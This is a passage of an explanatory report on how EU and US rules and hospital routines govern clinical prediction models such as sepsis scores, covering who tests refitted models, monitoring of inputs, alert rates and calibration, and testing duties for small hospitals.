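The AI Act classes AI software as high-risk if it needs a notified body's approval as a medical device, and will add further duties for such software. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a new start date of 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, so the final duties may be lighter.

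As the Act stands, makers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale. If a system keeps learning in use, the maker must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Few laws mention such feedback loops. Hospitals will have to monitor each system's operation and assign trained people to oversee it. If a hospital thinks a system has become a risk, it must suspend its use and tell the maker. A hospital that substantially modifies a system takes on the maker's duties, and refitting a vendor's model without the vendor's involvement could count as such a modification. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly.

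The exemptions for older products spare makers a lot of repeated paperwork, but they also give makers a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged.

### Who must test the refitted sepsis score

For the sepsis score in the example, the rules lead to different answers.

| Rule | Who tests the new version | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| US device law, no change plan | The maker | The FDA before release, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
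| US device law, authorised change plan | The maker, using the tests in the plan | Users, as the plan specifies |
| US health-record rules until 28 December 2026 | The rules set no test, but the vendor must disclose its results | Users, through an updated model card |
| US health-record rules afterwards | The rules set no test | Nobody, unless the hospital's contract requires it |
| EU device law | The maker | The notified body before release, if the change could affect safety or performance |
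| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | The maker, while the hospital monitors the score in use | The maker, if the hospital finds a risk |

None of the American rules in the table requires the hospital to test the new version on its own patients or to tell the vendor about the new antibiotic protocol that made the old version inaccurate. American hospitals must report deaths to which a device may have contributed, but a missed or late alert leaves little evidence, and staff may never suspect that the score contributed.

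A hospital should test a refitted model before staff use it, because refitting can change the number of alerts even when the score becomes more accurate. If the new version gives most patients a lower risk, fewer of them will reach the old alert threshold. Running both versions for a few weeks, with only the old one visible to staff, would show how many alerts the new one would send and which patients it would no longer flag.

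### A workable monitoring routine

A hospital does not need a research department for the most useful checks, several of which require no outcome data:

1. **Inputs, every day.** Count how often each important feature is missing or late. This would have revealed the change of heart rate codes in Boston at once.
2. **Alert rate, every week and by ward.** This would have caught the gradual rise in sepsis alerts at the German community hospital, which the AUROC missed. A sudden surge, like the one before Michigan's 2020 shutdown, would show up within days.
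3. **Calibration, every few months.** Compare the number of predicted events with the number that occurred, in the main patient groups as well as overall.
4. **Care and outcomes, every few months.** Record how staff responded to each alert, when treatment began and how the patient fared.
5. **Changes in practice, as they happen.** Keep a dated list of new protocols, order sets, tests and codes, and repeat the other checks after each one.

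Calibration takes the longest to check because events are rare. If a model predicts 40 sepsis cases in a month, chance alone can produce anything from 28 to 52, so the hospital would notice only an error of about 30% or more. A small hospital that expects 5 cases a month could see anything from 1 to 10, and would need eight months of data to notice an error of the same size.

One named person should have the authority to switch the model off, with a deputy for nights and holidays. ONC found that 74% of hospitals with predictive models hold more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them, most often a dedicated committee. Shared review is sensible, but a committee that meets monthly cannot respond to a sudden surge in alerts. The hospital should decide in advance what would justify a shutdown and how nurses will find deteriorating patients without the score.

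### When successful alerts look like drift

Alerts weaken this routine because they change the outcomes it measures. In the earlier fast-breathing example, the model predicts 380 deteriorations, 200 of them among the 1,000 flagged patients, but the hospital records only 260 because the nurses' visits prevent the rest. Lowering everyone's estimates to match would make them too low for the 9,000 patients whom the alerts never affected.

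Checking flagged and unflagged patients separately can help explain the shortfall. If the model predicted that 180 unflagged patients would deteriorate and 180 do, it is still accurate for that group, and it is plausible that alerts helped staff prevent deterioration in the flagged group. But a new treatment that helps only patients with fast breathing would produce the same figures.

Records of how staff responded to alerts can sometimes settle the question. If nurses visited only 100 of the flagged patients, and about 20 of those would have deteriorated without a visit, the visits cannot explain 120 missing events. If nurses visited nearly all the flagged patients, the cause remains uncertain, and the hospital needs a comparison group without alerts to determine it.

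### Stricter duties and small hospitals

The main argument for stricter duties comes from the surveys, which show that voluntary testing is least common at the hospitals with the fewest resources. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in health systems, but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Patients at independent hospitals are therefore more likely to have a score that nobody has checked locally. The original Epic sepsis model shows the risk of relying on the vendor's figures instead.

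The argument against a legal duty to test models is that testing could cost small hospitals a lot and yield little useful information. Healthcare Dive reports that health systems need governance structures and continual monitoring to manage these tools, and that only half of critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, used predictive models in 2024. A hospital that sees five sepsis cases a month has too few to measure calibration precisely. If the law required it to do so, it might stop using the model, which would harm patients if the alerts were helping. Nong and colleagues recommend technical support, assessment tools and education for such hospitals.

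Both arguments are sound, which favours dividing the work between vendors and hospitals. Vendors know when they have changed the software, and they could pool results from many small hospitals to get enough cases to check calibration. Even a small hospital can count missing inputs and alerts, and report changes in care, such as a new protocol, to the vendor. A law could assign these tasks without requiring every hospital to run its own validation study. Pooled results can still hide a problem at one site, because hospitals differ widely, as the revised Epic model's thresholds suggest. A small hospital whose alert rate differs sharply from that of similar hospitals would therefore still need outside help to find out why.
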